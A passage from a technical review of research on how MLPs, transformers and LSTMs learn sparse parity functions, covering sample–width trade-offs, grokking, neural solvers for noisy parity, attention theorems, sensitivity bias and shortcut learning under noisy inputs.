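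The proof for a complete network requires an extra factor of n² in the number of examples, but according to the paper, gradient clipping can remove it. At one extreme, where s is proportional to n, the network can be small but needs a great deal of data. The width grows as n^k at the other extreme, where s is constant. A unit with fewer than k nonzero weights can also help if it starts with some of the relevant bits, because it then has fewer to find.

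To test whether the same trade-off appears in ordinary training, the researchers trained networks about 200,000 times on fixed training sets. They varied the size of the training set from 100 to a million examples and the width of the network from 10 to 100,000 units. Wide networks learned from training sets far smaller than n^k, succeeded more often and took fewer steps. This is striking because, according to standard theory, a larger network can more easily memorise its training examples. Starting each unit with only two nonzero weights improved the results further.

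Width helps when the training set is fixed, because a unit that needs too many examples may never find S, and extra units raise the chance that at least one can learn from the data available. This is compatible with Barak and colleagues' finding that learning times levelled off in wide networks, because they used new examples at every step, so a slow unit could still get enough data with more training.

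In some of the narrower networks, a larger training set lowered the success rate or lengthened training, but this effect disappeared at larger widths. The researchers also tried wide networks and sparse starting weights on 16 real tabular datasets. Greater width usually improved accuracy, and sparse starting weights sometimes did. Some of the networks beat well-tuned random forests, a standard method for such data.

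### What changes before the jump on a fixed training set

An MLP may memorise its training examples first and learn the parity only later, a delay known as grokking. Barak and colleagues found that weight decay widened the range of training set sizes at which this happened, but that too much weight decay stopped the network from learning at all.

*Two Speeds of Learning* examines what happens during the delay, on sparse parity with n = 40 and k = 3 and on two arithmetic tasks. It divides each network into its final layer, the readout, and everything before it, the encoder. The readout can separate the two labels only if the encoder places their strings in different regions. To measure how well the encoder does this, the researchers project its output onto random subspaces and find how many dimensions are needed for a flat boundary to separate the labels about half the time. A lower number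 indicates a better encoder.

This number fell throughout training. Across the three tasks, for both MLPs and transformers, 20% to 80% of the fall on training examples came before accuracy on new examples began to rise. On new examples, the share was 5% to 50%. According to an earlier account of grokking, the encoder hardly changes until accuracy on new examples jumps. The upper ends of these ranges contradict that account, but a share of 5% nearly fits it.

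The readout meanwhile adapted to the training examples. Its gradients pointed towards the correct labels more strongly for training examples than for new ones. This difference was usually largest after the network had fitted its training set but before accuracy on new examples rose, and it was much smaller in control runs without this delay. Accuracy on new examples thus jumps, even though the encoder improves gradually, because the readout can't at first use that improvement on them.

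### Neural networks against Gaussian elimination

*Practically Solving LPN in High Noise Regimes Faster Using Neural Networks* (Jiang, Wen and Chen, 2023) tested whether a trained network could beat a classical algorithm at very high noise. It used dense parities, in which nearly half the positions are relevant. For n = 26 and η = 0.498, the neural network method took 66 minutes on eight GPUs. Esser, Kübler and May reported in 2017 that repeated Gaussian elimination took 3.12 days on 64 processor cores.

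The network solved only part of the problem. Jiang and colleagues first tried every combination for six of the positions, which left a problem with 20 positions. At this noise level, the trained network was right on only about 52% of clean examples. Gaussian elimination on the network's predictions then found the exact parity in under two minutes. These predictions beat chance by about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for the original labels, so checking a candidate parity takes about a hundredth as many examples.

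Hardware accounts for part of the 68-fold difference in time. Jiang and colleagues put the cost of their eight GPUs at about $10,000, roughly the same as a server with 128 cores. Doubling the cores could at best halve the time for elimination, so the network method would still be about 34 times faster.

Jiang and colleagues also tested smaller problems, and those tests show how much the result depends on noise. They counted a network as successful when it reached 80% accuracy on clean examples, and counted elimination as successful when it found the right parity in at least seven of ten attempts. The times below are for one GPU and one 64-core processor.

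| n | η | Neural network | Gaussian elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 39 s | 0.4 s |
| 20 | 0.49 | 197 s | 22 s |
| 20 | 0.495 | 323 s | 312 s |
| 20 | 0.498 | 730 s | 6,407 s |
| 30 | 0.4 | 139 s | 26 s |
| 30 | 0.45 | 374 s | 682 s |
| 30 | 0.49 | 1,576 s | no success in 3 hours |

Elimination is therefore faster until the noise is close to ½, but it is a poor choice for problems this small. With n = 26 there are only 67 million subsets, and the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform can compute the correlations of all of them with the labels at once. This takes about 1.7 billion additions and subtractions, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. About 11 million examples would be enough, and Jiang and colleagues had 110 million. They point out that they didn't compare their method with this transform. Their result shows that a network can beat repeated elimination at high noise,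 but not that networks are the fastest way to solve the problem.

Small problems with extreme noise arise in practice as the last stage of attacks on larger ones. The block method adds examples to shorten the strings, but this raises the noise. At η = 0.25, a sum of eight labels has a noise rate of about 0.498. Jiang and colleagues used this to solve a problem with n = 125 and η = 0.25 in about 3.5 hours, compared with 4.22 days for the earlier method. By their account, Wiggers and Samardjiska had already solved n = 150 at the same noise rate in under five hours on 80 cores, by improving the block stage instead.

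Jiang and colleagues also measured how few examples a network needs, at noise rates where the hidden set is smaller. To decide whether a position is in S, they removed that bit from the strings and trained on two versions of the labels, one for each possible answer. Only the version for the right answer gives a parity that the network can learn from the remaining bits. For n = 40, the next table compares the number of examples at which this worked about two times in three with the number that is enough to find S with 99% probability by testing every subset.

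| η | k | Examples for the network | Examples for testing every subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | about 1,450 | about 200 |
| 0.2 | 8 | about 65,500 | about 510 |
| 0.3 | 12 | about 1.5 million | about 1,350 |

The network came within a factor of about seven at k = 4 but needed more than a thousand times as many examples at k = 12. Weight decay reduced the number of examples it needed, and networks with one hidden layer did better than deeper ones.

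## What changes when the network is a transformer?

In an MLP, every hidden unit has its own weight for each input bit. A transformer instead applies the same weights at every position and distinguishes positions by position codes, vectors that it combines with the tokens. It can therefore pick out the k of n positions that determine the parity with very few trained weights. Theory confirms that transformers need fewer weights, but neither theory nor experiment has shown that they find the hidden bits with less search.

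### Selecting positions with few weights

An attention head gives every position a score and distributes its attention in proportion to the exponentials of the scores. If the k positions in S have score s and all the others have score 0, S receives a share of

k·e^s / (k·e^s + n − k).

For this share to reach 90%, s must be about 4.4 for n = 40 and k = 4, and about 6.8 for n = 1,000 and k = 10. The required score grows only with the logarithm of n.

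Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*, show that a few weights can produce such scores. They arrange the positions in a circle, so that the code of position i is the sine and cosine of 2πi/n, and let each head point in one direction. The position nearest to that direction gets the highest score, so two numbers per head can select any position, and k heads can select all of S. A small MLP then classifies the number of 1s as odd or even. The whole network has 18k+2 parameters, however long the string is. But long strings require high precision. At n = 1,000, the codes of neighbouring positions almost coincide, so a head has to magnify its scores about 150,000 times to put 90% of its attention on one position.

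A feed-forward network such as an MLP can represent a parity with 2k+2 parameters if its designer knows S and connects only the bits in S. If S is unknown, the network needs at least n parameters, because a bit without a connection can't affect the output and gradient descent never adds connections.

### The theorem for two relevant bits

Han and Ghoshdastidar first stated that gradient descent with exact gradients and a fixed output network can train their k heads for any k. But the convergence rate in their proof contains the factor 2^−(n+1), so the number of steps needed to guarantee convergence grows as 2^n. At n = 40 that is on the order of a trillion steps, while an exhaustive search would test only 91,390 subsets of four positions.

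The current version of *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* covers only k = 2, and training takes a single gradient step. The transformer has two heads and frozen random position codes, each D numbers long. Each head computes a weighted average of the input bits, and a fixed output layer multiplies the two averages. Training changes only the two vectors that determine the heads' scores, so there are 2D trained weights, where D is at least (log n)^4. The second vector starts as the negative of the first.

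At the start, each head gives every position about 1/n of its attention. If the relevant bits are x₁ and x₂, the product of the two heads' averages contains the correct term, x₁x₂, with a weight of about 2/n². More attention on either bit would increase that weight, so the relevant positions get a gradient of order 1/n². The gradient on the other positions is about √(log n / D) times as large. A step of size at least D^(3/2)·n² turns this difference into a large gap between attention scores. For n = 100 and the smallest permitted D, the step size is about 95 million. After that one step, each head puts nearly all its attention on one relevant bit, and the two heads very probably attend to different ones.

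This reduces the number of parameters but not the amount of search. The theorem uses the exact gradient, which averages over all 2^n strings, and a sample must be very large to reveal a difference of order 1/n². Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that D·n⁴ examples are enough. For k = 2, the single ReLU unit that Barak and colleagues analysed needs only on the order of n examples. In statistical-query terms, training the transformer takes few queries, but each needs a very precise answer.

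The theorem's bound on examples is far above what the transformer needed in practice. Han and Ghoshdastidar trained the transformer with D = 60 on strings of 40 to 600 bits, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples and 50 runs per setting. At n = 40, the formula D·n⁴ gives 154 million examples. But the number of examples it needed still grew roughly in proportion to n, which is only about the same as for the ReLU unit.

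The saving in parameters also needs qualification. It doesn't count the n·D numbers in the frozen position codes. The argument about feed-forward networks shows that every bit needs a connection, but not that every connection has to be trained. And if D equals (ln n)⁴, the two heads have fewer than n trained weights only when n is above about 19,000.

The fixed output layer helps a lot, because it has the product of two bits built in. Han and Ghoshdastidar tested how much such a layer helps on parities of three bits. Three heads with a fixed product as output learned quickly at both n = 40 and n = 100. Six heads with a trainable two-layer network succeeded in only some runs at n = 40. At n = 100 they succeeded only with the longest position codes, which had 90 numbers.

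The first version of the paper also covers the case where the attention stays frozen and only the output network learns. With h heads, some position then receives at most about 5h/n of each head's attention on almost every string. If that position is in S, flipping its bit barely changes the output, unless the later weights are large enough to magnify the change. With four heads and n = 1,000, the bound no longer applies once the product of the norms of the two later layers reaches 12.5, so it rules out only networks with fairly small weights.

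### Four relevant bits out of forty

The best-known evidence in favour of transformers comes from Bhattamishra and colleagues, who compared them with LSTMs. Besides the noisy four-bit parities described earlier, they tested clean labels and parity over all 40 bits, again with 30,000 training examples. They tuned both kinds of network over many depths, widths and learning rates. The LSTMs failed on four-bit parity and succeeded on parity over all 40 bits, while the transformers did the reverse.

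| Label | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 bits, clean | finds the rule | memorises, about 50% on new strings |
| Parity of 4 bits, 5–20% of training labels flipped | finds the rule, about 1−η on the training labels | memorises, about 50% on new strings |
| Parity of all 40 bits, clean | fails to fit the training set | finds the rule |

The noise result depends on when training stops, because some transformers started to memorise the flipped labels long after they had found the rule. Dropout and weight decay are two standard ways to discourage memorisation, but increasing them only delayed it in the LSTMs. Increasing them further left the LSTMs unable to fit the training set at all. Learned position codes didn't help the LSTMs either. On strings of up to 20 bits, both transformers and LSTMs learned both kinds of parity.

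Transformers needed surprisingly little data to learn the parity of four bits out of 40. They could do it with 2,500 examples in fewer than 10,000 steps, but with 1,000 examples they memorised the data in every run. Some of the deeper transformers also memorised the data with 5,000 to 10,000 examples. For n = 50 and k = 3, Bhattamishra and colleagues confirmed that transformers could learn every function of three bits with 10% label noise. For n = 100 and k = 5, where there are 75 million possible subsets of five bits, the researchers couldn't get good results.

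These experiments show that transformers have an advantage over LSTMs, but not over neural networks in general. The feed-forward networks of Jiang and colleagues needed only about 1,450 examples for n = 40 and k = 4, even with 10% of the labels flipped. The two studies defined success differently, so their numbers don't show which network is better, but they give no reason to think that an MLP needs more data than a transformer on a problem of this size.

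### A preference for low sensitivity

Bhattamishra and colleagues relate their results to sensitivity (how many single-bit flips change the output), which is far lower for a four-bit parity than for a function that memorises its training examples. If transformers tend to learn low-sensitivity functions among those that fit the training set, they should learn the sparse parity rather than memorise. The same tendency should make parity over all 40 bits harder to learn, because it has the highest possible sensitivity.

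They found such a preference before any training. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers computed functions of much lower sensitivity than LSTMs did. Among 10 million small LSTMs reading five-bit strings, about one in 30,000 computed the parity of all five bits, while none of 10 million transformers did. With the usual starting weights, both kinds of network had low sensitivity and the difference was smaller.

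The preference also appeared in training. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave 1,000 random 40-bit strings random labels and trained both kinds of network until they made no training errors. The transformers learned functions with lower sensitivity. In another test, the first bit of a 30-bit string determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of only four. LSTMs fitted all 15,000 training examples, but on new strings they predicted only the full parity correctly. Transformers learned the four-bit parity almost perfectly but stayed at chance on the half of the strings labelled with the full parity, even in training, so their training accuracy levelled off at about 75%.

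Bhattamishra and colleagues say that this preference does not directly explain why transformers learn sparse parities. It could explain why a transformer prefers a four-bit parity to memorisation, but not which one it learns, because all 91,390 four-bit parities on 40 bits have the same sensitivity. They expect that training finds the right one through a process like the one Barak and colleagues described, in which the gradient is slightly larger on the relevant bits.

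The two rules may also just suit different architectures. An LSTM reads one bit at a time and can track full parity by storing whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For sparse parity it must also keep track of its position in the string, whereas a transformer can attend directly to the relevant positions. When Bhattamishra and colleagues inserted meaningless tokens between the bits, so that the relevant bits no longer had fixed positions, transformers lost most of their advantage. They also found that transformers trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews had no lower sensitivity than LSTMs.

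### Why parity over all the bits is hard

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the difficulty of full parity to the averaging in attention. When a head averages over n positions, flipping one bit typically changes the result by only about 1/n, but for parity it must reverse the output. The network must therefore magnify small differences, which it can do with large weights or layer normalisation. Layer normalisation divides a vector's entries by their standard deviation, so it greatly magnifies small differences when the standard deviation is tiny.

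It magnifies the effects of small changes in the weights too. Hahn and Rofin measure these with sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a small random change to the weights. For a transformer with outputs of ±1, they prove that on very long strings the sharpness is at least

(sensitivity / n) − L·e^(−Ω(D)),

where L is the number of layers and D the width of the network. The last term is negligible in wide networks. For full parity the sensitivity is n, so the sharpness is close to 1 however small the change in the weights. This is the value it would have if the output dropped from ±1 to 0 on every string. Gradient descent would have to hit an extremely small target in the space of weights. For a k-bit parity with k fixed, the bound is k/n, which goes to zero as the strings get longer, so the theorem gives no reason for sparse parities to be hard.

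Experiments on short strings are consistent with this. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and kept only the runs that learned the function. Sharpness rose steadily with length for full parity, but hardly at all for the majority vote, the first bit or the average of the bits. For parity of 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the error fell to zero. They also trained transformers on part of the truth table of random functions of ten bits, then used them to fill in the rest. The completed functions had lower sensitivity than the originals, and transformers trained on the full tables of the completed functions had lower sharpness. This connects the preference for low sensitivity to the shape of the training error.

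The theorem describes that shape in the limit of long strings. It doesn't describe the path training takes, and it covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) examines a different source of sharpness. When a transformer counts the relevant 1s, its MLP has to approximate a function that alternates between odd and even. A parity of more bits requires more alternations and larger weights, which should make the error surface curve more sharply. Unlike Hahn and Rofin's limit, this reasoning could also explain why a sparse parity becomes harder as k grows.

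### When a smaller training set works better

Paren compared transformers with MLPs on parities in which half of the bits are relevant (k = n/2), which is not the sparse regime. Sensitivity then grows in proportion to n, and Hahn and Rofin's bound would be ½ instead of zero. However, their theorem does not cover Paren's transformer, in which each position can attend only to earlier ones.

Each run took 10,000 steps with batches of 256 examples, or stopped early when training accuracy reached 99.99%. With clean labels and n = 16, the transformer scored 90.2% on new strings after training on 2,400 examples, 100% with 8,000 and 73.6% with 80,000. With fresh examples in every batch, it learned parities at n = 8, averaged 78.5% at n = 10 and stayed at chance from n = 12 on. The transformers of Barak and colleagues learned parities of up to four bits out of 30 from fresh examples, but with up to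 100,000 steps. There are 27,405 ways to choose four positions out of 30 and only 924 to choose six out of 12, so the number of subsets alone doesn't determine how hard a parity is for a transformer.

Paren then repeated the experiments with 1.25 steps per training example, so the network saw each example about 320 times regardless of the size of the training set. The table gives the transformer's accuracy, in per cent, first on training examples and then on new ones.

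| Training examples | n = 18, 10,000 steps | n = 22, 10,000 steps | n = 18, scaled steps | n = 22, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 / 53.7 | 99.2 / 49.4 | 81.7 / 49.4 | 83.1 / 49.5 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 / 75.7 | 82.5 / 51.0 | 86.7 / 70.5 | 82.2 / 50.6 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 / 54.9 | 60.3 / 55.0 | 79.2 / 61.0 | 90.4 / 59.7 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 / 50.1 | 50.7 / 49.9 | 100 / 100 | 87.6 / 60.0 |
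| 240,000 | – | – | 100 / 100 | 77.1 / 70.2 |
| Fresh examples | 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 50.1 | – | – |

With 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the smallest training set and failed to fit the larger ones. At n = 18, it only needed more steps with 80,000 examples, so more data is not an obstacle in itself. With 2,400 examples, it might still have found the rule if training had continued. Early stopping ends a run soon after the transformer memorises its training set, and Barak et al. and Bhattamishra et al. both saw networks find the rule only after that point.

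For 8,000 examples, the scaled number of steps is also 10,000, so the two entries in that row for n = 18 come from identical settings. They differ by five percentage points on new strings, which shows how much the averages vary by chance. Many of the averages on new strings are close to 60% or 70%, as they would be if one or two of the five runs succeeded and the others stayed at 50%.

This affects how to read the last column. Paren points out that the transformer reached a lower training accuracy with 240,000 examples than with 24,000, despite ten times as many steps. Paren concludes that diverse data slow training down even when the number of steps grows with the data. But accuracy on new strings was higher with the larger dataset. If one run in five found the rule with 24,000 examples and two in five did with 240,000, the other runs averaged about 88% and 62% training accuracy, respectively.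 The lower training accuracy would then mean that the unsuccessful runs memorised less, not that the rule was harder to find. The scaled runs also change the amount of data and the number of steps together, so they can't separate the two effects.

The evidence for a slowdown is much stronger when the number of steps is fixed. Repetition alone can't explain the slowdown at n = 12, where there are only 4,096 possible strings and a fresh stream of 2.56 million examples contains each about 625 times. A training set of 80,000 examples contains practically all the same strings, yet the transformer scored 97.5% with it and 49.9% with the fresh stream. (At this length, most of the test strings also occur in the training set, so the score is weak evidence of generalisation.) The main difference is that some strings occur more often than others in the fixed set, and this imbalance persists throughout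 training, while in the stream it changes from batch to batch and averages out.

In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that repeating a small dataset speeds up training on several algorithmic tasks, across different architectures and optimisers. They attribute the speedup to sampling biases, which are stronger in small datasets and help the network's layers grow at suitable rates. For example, the accidental correlation between the label and a wrong parity is typically about 1/√N in a sample of N examples, or 0.011 for 8,000 examples and 0.0035 for 80,000. Paren suspects that diverse data weaken the useful part of the gradient relative to its noise, but didn't measure the gradients.

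Two further experiments fit this explanation. Paren trained a transformer on a tenth of an 80,000-example set for part of the run, then on the whole set. The best of three schedules used the small subset for 90% of the steps. In the other experiment, doubling the transformer's width and the number of steps while increasing the data from 8,000 to 240,000 examples lowered accuracy.

### Transformers and MLPs compared

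The MLPs in Paren's experiments improved steadily with more data. With 10,000 steps, they reliably learned parities on 16 bits from 8,000 examples and on 22 bits from 80,000. Even an MLP with about 2,000 parameters learned parities on up to 18 bits from fresh examples, while a transformer with about 40,000 parameters struggled with eight bits.

With label noise between 0 and 40%, the order partly reversed. Paren tested both networks on clean strings and scaled the number of steps to the amount of data. The MLPs often memorised the flipped labels, and they lost more accuracy than the transformers as the noise increased. The transformers lost more than the MLPs as the parities grew longer. Larger training sets made both differences bigger.

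The networks differed in more than their architecture. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters. It trained with weight decay, dropout and gradient clipping, while the MLP had no weight decay or dropout. Weight decay and dropout matter most for the noise result because both discourage memorisation, and an MLP trained with them might have been less affected by noise. Barak and colleagues' MLP learned a three-bit parity with 49% of the labels flipped when it trained on fresh examples, which it had no chance to memorise.

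The transformer's learning rate was also a third of the MLP's. Paren repeated some transformer experiments with the MLP's learning rate, and performance still rose and then fell as the training set grew. So the lower rate doesn't explain that pattern, though it may have contributed to the difference in speed between the two networks. A lack of parameters is unlikely to explain the transformer's difficulty with long parities, since it had far more than the MLP.

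Paren also found that MLPs were about ten times as efficient on a harder task that combined five parities, measuring efficiency as the number of parameters times the number of training steps. Paren contrasts this with the theorem of Han and Ghoshdastidar, but the two results concern different problems. The theorem concerns the number of trained weights for two relevant bits in very long strings, where ignoring most positions greatly reduces that number. When half the positions are relevant, attention can ignore far fewer of them, and selecting each relevant bit with its own head would take n/2 heads.

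Sparsity may not be the most important factor in Paren's setting, though. Paren tested the parity of four relevant bits in strings of 14 to 20 bits, with 15% label noise. The number of irrelevant bits had little effect except when data were scarce. A transformer's ability to ignore irrelevant positions would therefore help little at these lengths, and the difficulty of combining many relevant bits would remain. Paren's transformers also had to learn how to combine the bits, whereas the theorem's fixed output layer does this from the start.

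## Do transformers settle for a shortcut when one is available?

Sparse parity on its own offers no shortcut, because the label is uncorrelated with every smaller group of bits and no easier rule beats guessing. Researchers have to create one by placing an easier cue next to the parity, withholding some strings from training, or flipping input bits and changing the target. In these experiments, transformers often learn a simpler rule than the one that produced the labels. In most cases, though, either the simpler rule fits the training data at least as well as the target, or training ended before the transformer found the target. There is little evidence that transformers keep a shortcut when they have enough data and training time to find a better rule.

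### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the distinction between a cue's predictivity (how often it matches the label) and its availability (how easily a network learns to use it). A shortcut is more available than the intended rule but less predictive.

Using a less predictive cue isn't always a mistake, because two imperfect cues can be more accurate together than either is alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They measure how much more closely a network's decisions follow the shortcut than the more predictive cue, subtract the same figure for the best classifier, and count the difference as shortcut bias.

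In one test, the better cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal in the input was 64 times as strong. MLPs relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier did, and deeper MLPs relied on it even more. Linear models had little bias toward the shortcut, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

Paren applies the terms "availability" and "predictivity" to parities. Each cue is the parity of half the bits in its own block of the string. Longer blocks make a cue less available because the relevant bits could be any of more possible sets. A 4-bit block has six possible pairs, while a 12-bit block has 924 possible sets of six. To set a cue's predictivity, Paren flips one of its relevant bits in some examples so that the cue gives the wrong label.

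### How an easy cue delays a harder parity

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained MLPs with 100 hidden units on strings with two parities, each over a separate group of bits. The longer parity always gave the label. The shorter one, the cue, matched the label on a fraction α of the strings, called its predictivity. When the cue used four bits, the longer parity used ten and α was 0.9, the networks learned the cue first and the longer parity later.

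The model learns the cue first because the cue has a larger Fourier gap, the difference in gradient between relevant and irrelevant bits. For the single ReLU unit that Barak and colleagues analysed, with n = 51, a two-bit cue with α = 0.9 has a gap about 38 times that of a four-bit parity that always matches the label. The cue would have the larger gap even if it matched the label on only 52% of strings.

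Once the network has learned the cue, the rest of the rule takes longer to learn. With the usual classification loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. A network that uses the cue with the right confidence gives the wrong label a probability of 1−α when the cue is right, and α when it is wrong. The average is 2α(1−α), compared with ½ for a network that is still guessing. The gradient towards the harder parity therefore shrinks by a factor of

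4α(1−α).

This value is 0.96 at α = 0.6, 0.36 at α = 0.9 and 0.04 at α = 0.99. Qiu and colleagues' networks still learned the harder parity perfectly at α = 0.99. They trained on fresh examples, so the cue only delayed learning the rule. With limited data, slower learning coincided with lower final accuracy.

At α = 1 the factor is zero, because the cue leaves no errors to correct. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that when a two-layer ReLU network learns a two-bit parity, a linear cue competes with the parity and eventually suppresses it. The cue is certain to dominate when it correlates with the label as strongly as possible.

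A network can also retain a cue that it no longer needs. Qiu and colleagues could still read a strong cue from the last hidden layer after the network had learned the harder parity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), an MLP learned both an easy linear feature and a parity, and the linear feature accounted for far more of the variation in its hidden layer. Finding a cue inside a network therefore doesn't show that its answers depend on that cue. That can be tested by flipping the cue's bits and checking whether the output changes.

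These results are for MLPs. The delay comes from the loss, so it should affect transformers too, but its length depends on how quickly each kind of network learns the two rules.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

Withholding some strings can make a simpler rule exactly as good as parity in training. Take the parity of two bits, written as x₁x₂, and leave out every string in which both are −1. On all the remaining strings,

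x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

The product x₁x₂ and the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 differ only on the missing strings, where both bits are −1, so the product is +1 and the sum is −3. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) trained transformers on 15-bit strings with these cases left out, and they learned a function very close to the sum. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) describes a similar task with three-bit products. Leaving out the strings where three particular bits are all −1 makes one of the products equal to a combination of one- and two-bit terms on the remaining strings.

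This shows a preference for the sum, since the training data fit both rules equally well. But choosing the sum isn't an error given that data, and a learner would need a prior assumption in favour of parity to choose parity instead.

Transformers also do not always learn the rule that multiplies the fewest bits together. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) trained a transformer to report whether all of 20 bits were 1. In training, at most one bit was 0, and it was never one of the last five. A sum of the first 15 bits fits those examples without multiplying any bits together, but it fails when the 0 is among the last five. The transformer scored 100% on test strings of that kind, so how simple a rule is for a transformer depends on more than its degree as a polynomial.

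### Why noisy inputs give parity no shortcut

Peters and colleagues tested whether transformers trained with feature noise, which flips each input bit with probability p, can label clean strings. For the parity with n = 20 and k = 4, they trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs on 5,000 examples at each flip rate, with random starting weights and settings.

Without noise, transformers and LSTMs found the parity about equally often. With noise, transformers still found it in some runs, though many failed, while LSTMs almost never found it. Runs tended to end either with the parity learned or with accuracy near chance, so the networks differed in how often training succeeded. In similar experiments with the majority vote of three or five hidden bits, the typical transformer did better at moderate noise than the best of 300 LSTMs.

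The 5,000 examples are enough to identify the hidden bits at low flip rates but not at high ones. At p = 0.1, testing every subset needs about 620 examples, by the formula. At p = 0.3, the noisy label's correlation with the true parity is 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026, while the best of the 4,844 wrong subsets would typically reach about 0.05 by chance. Any network's failure at that flip rate is therefore due to insufficient data.

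Success on parity is weak evidence about whether transformers settle for shortcuts, because parity remains the best predictor when the inputs are noisy. For parity, feature noise is equivalent to label noise at a rate that is below one half and the same for every noisy string. The parity of the noisy string is therefore always the more likely label, so a transformer that minimises its errors on noisy data will also be right on clean data.

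Weinberger and Shayevitz (2018), in *Self-Predicting Boolean Functions*, call functions with this property self-predicting. They prove that every parity has it at every flip rate, as does the majority vote of an odd number of bits. Most functions have it only when noise is low. Any function of k bits is its own best predictor if the chance that none of them flips is above one half, which means a flip rate p below 1 − 2^(−1/k), or about 9.4% for k = 7. At flip rates slightly above 1/n, the share of n-bit functions that are self-predicting is doubly exponentially small in n.

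### A function with a simpler best predictor

Suppose the label is bit 1, flipped when bits 2 and 3 are both 1, or x₁ XOR (x₂ AND x₃). Without noise, copying bit 1 gives the right label 75% of the time.

If noise flips each bit with probability p and the observed bits at positions 2 and 3 are both 1, the chance that both were originally 1 is (1−p)². This falls below one half when p exceeds 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293. Above that threshold, a reversal is never more likely than not, so the best prediction is bit 1.

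| Flip rate p | Accuracy of the true function on noisy strings | Accuracy of "copy bit 1" on noisy strings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 82.4% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 69.2% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 59.8% | 60.0% |
| 0.4 | 53.6% | 55% |

The simpler rule also has lower sensitivity. On average, an input has one bit whose flip changes the output, instead of two. At p = 0.3, the simpler rule is the best choice for the training distribution, but a learner that picks it will be wrong on a quarter of clean strings.

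The noisy data contain enough information to recover the true function if p is known. Noise multiplies the Fourier coefficient of each subset of k bits by (1−2p)ᵏ. At p = 0.3, the coefficient for bit 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the magnitude of the coefficient for all three bits falls from 0.5 to 0.032. Dividing the coefficients by 0.4 and 0.4³, respectively, restores them. But ordinary training rewards accurate predictions on noisy strings, and this correction would make those predictions worse.

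### Random functions of a few bits

To see how typical parity is, Peters and colleagues trained transformers on 3,200 random k-juntas with 5 to 7 relevant bits out of 10, using flip rates from 0 to 0.3 and 5,000 training examples. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy validation strings, with little overfitting, but usually missed the target. They found the target only when its accuracy and sensitivity were both close to those of the best noisy predictor.

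The best noisy predictor was never more sensitive than the target in this sample. Peters and colleagues also prove that for random functions of many bits, the best predictor is less sensitive than the target on average. The target's sensitivity is about 0.5n, while the best predictor's is about 0.43n at p = 0.1 and 0.24n at p = 0.3. Some specially chosen functions are exceptions.

Peters and colleagues attribute the failures to both this fact and the transformers' preference for functions of low sensitivity. But the failures can be explained without that preference. Given enough data, a learner with no preference would also move towards the best noisy predictor, because that minimises its errors. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in accuracy grows with the gap in sensitivity, and that either could make the target harder to learn.

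### The trap function

To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues looked for a target that was much more sensitive than the best predictor but almost as accurate on noisy strings. They chose a function of eight bits, hidden among 14, that is true when exactly three or four of those eight are 1. The flip rate was 0.2.

When a noisy string has two 1s among the eight bits, there is a 51.8% chance that the original had three or four. The best predictor for noisy input therefore outputs "true" for two, three or four 1s. Its sensitivity is 2.625, compared with 3.5 for the target.

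The next table compares this trap with the three-bit function above and with another function Peters and colleagues tested, a majority vote that is true when at least two of four hidden bits are 1. The last column gives the number of examples at which the best predictor's expected lead over the target equals the typical variation due to chance.

| Target | p | Best rule for noisy strings | Noisy accuracy: best rule / target | Best rule's accuracy on clean strings | Examples |
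|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ XOR (x₂ AND x₃) | 0.3 | copy bit 1 | 60.0% / 59.8% | 75% | 62,500 |
| Three or four 1s out of eight | 0.2 | two, three or four 1s | 62.4% / 62.0% | 89% | 7,300 |
| At least two 1s out of four | 0.32 | at least one 1 | 70.2% / 68.0% | 75% | 530 |

For the trap function, Peters and colleagues used 10,000 training examples and selected a data set on which the best predictor had hardly any advantage. The transformers still moved towards the simpler rule, although some runs came much closer to the target than others. A learner with no preference between the two rules should have reached the target more often. This is the best evidence in their paper that the preference for low sensitivity matters, but it comes from one function and one selected data set. They also reported each run at its highest accuracy on noisy validation strings, which can itself favour the simpler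 rule.

The LSTMs missed the target for another reason: they memorised the training examples.

Peters and colleagues then added the term −λI to the loss, where I approximates the sensitivity of the network's current function and λ sets the term's strength. Because training lowers the loss, the added term rewards more sensitive functions. (The abstract describes a penalty on high-sensitivity solutions, the reverse of the formula's effect.) With λ = 1, most transformer runs moved much closer to the target, and some learned it.

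So the transformers could represent the target and training could reach it, which means the original failure was not due to a lack of capacity. However, the remedy worked only for a narrow range of λ, and someone with only noisy data would have no direct way to tell which value was right.

The same term didn't help with the majority vote of four bits. The simpler rule leads by more than two percentage points there, so a few thousand examples clearly favour it. A model that misses the target is then inferring correctly from the noisy data, and a preference for complex functions would have to override that evidence to make it learn the target.

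### Two parities side by side

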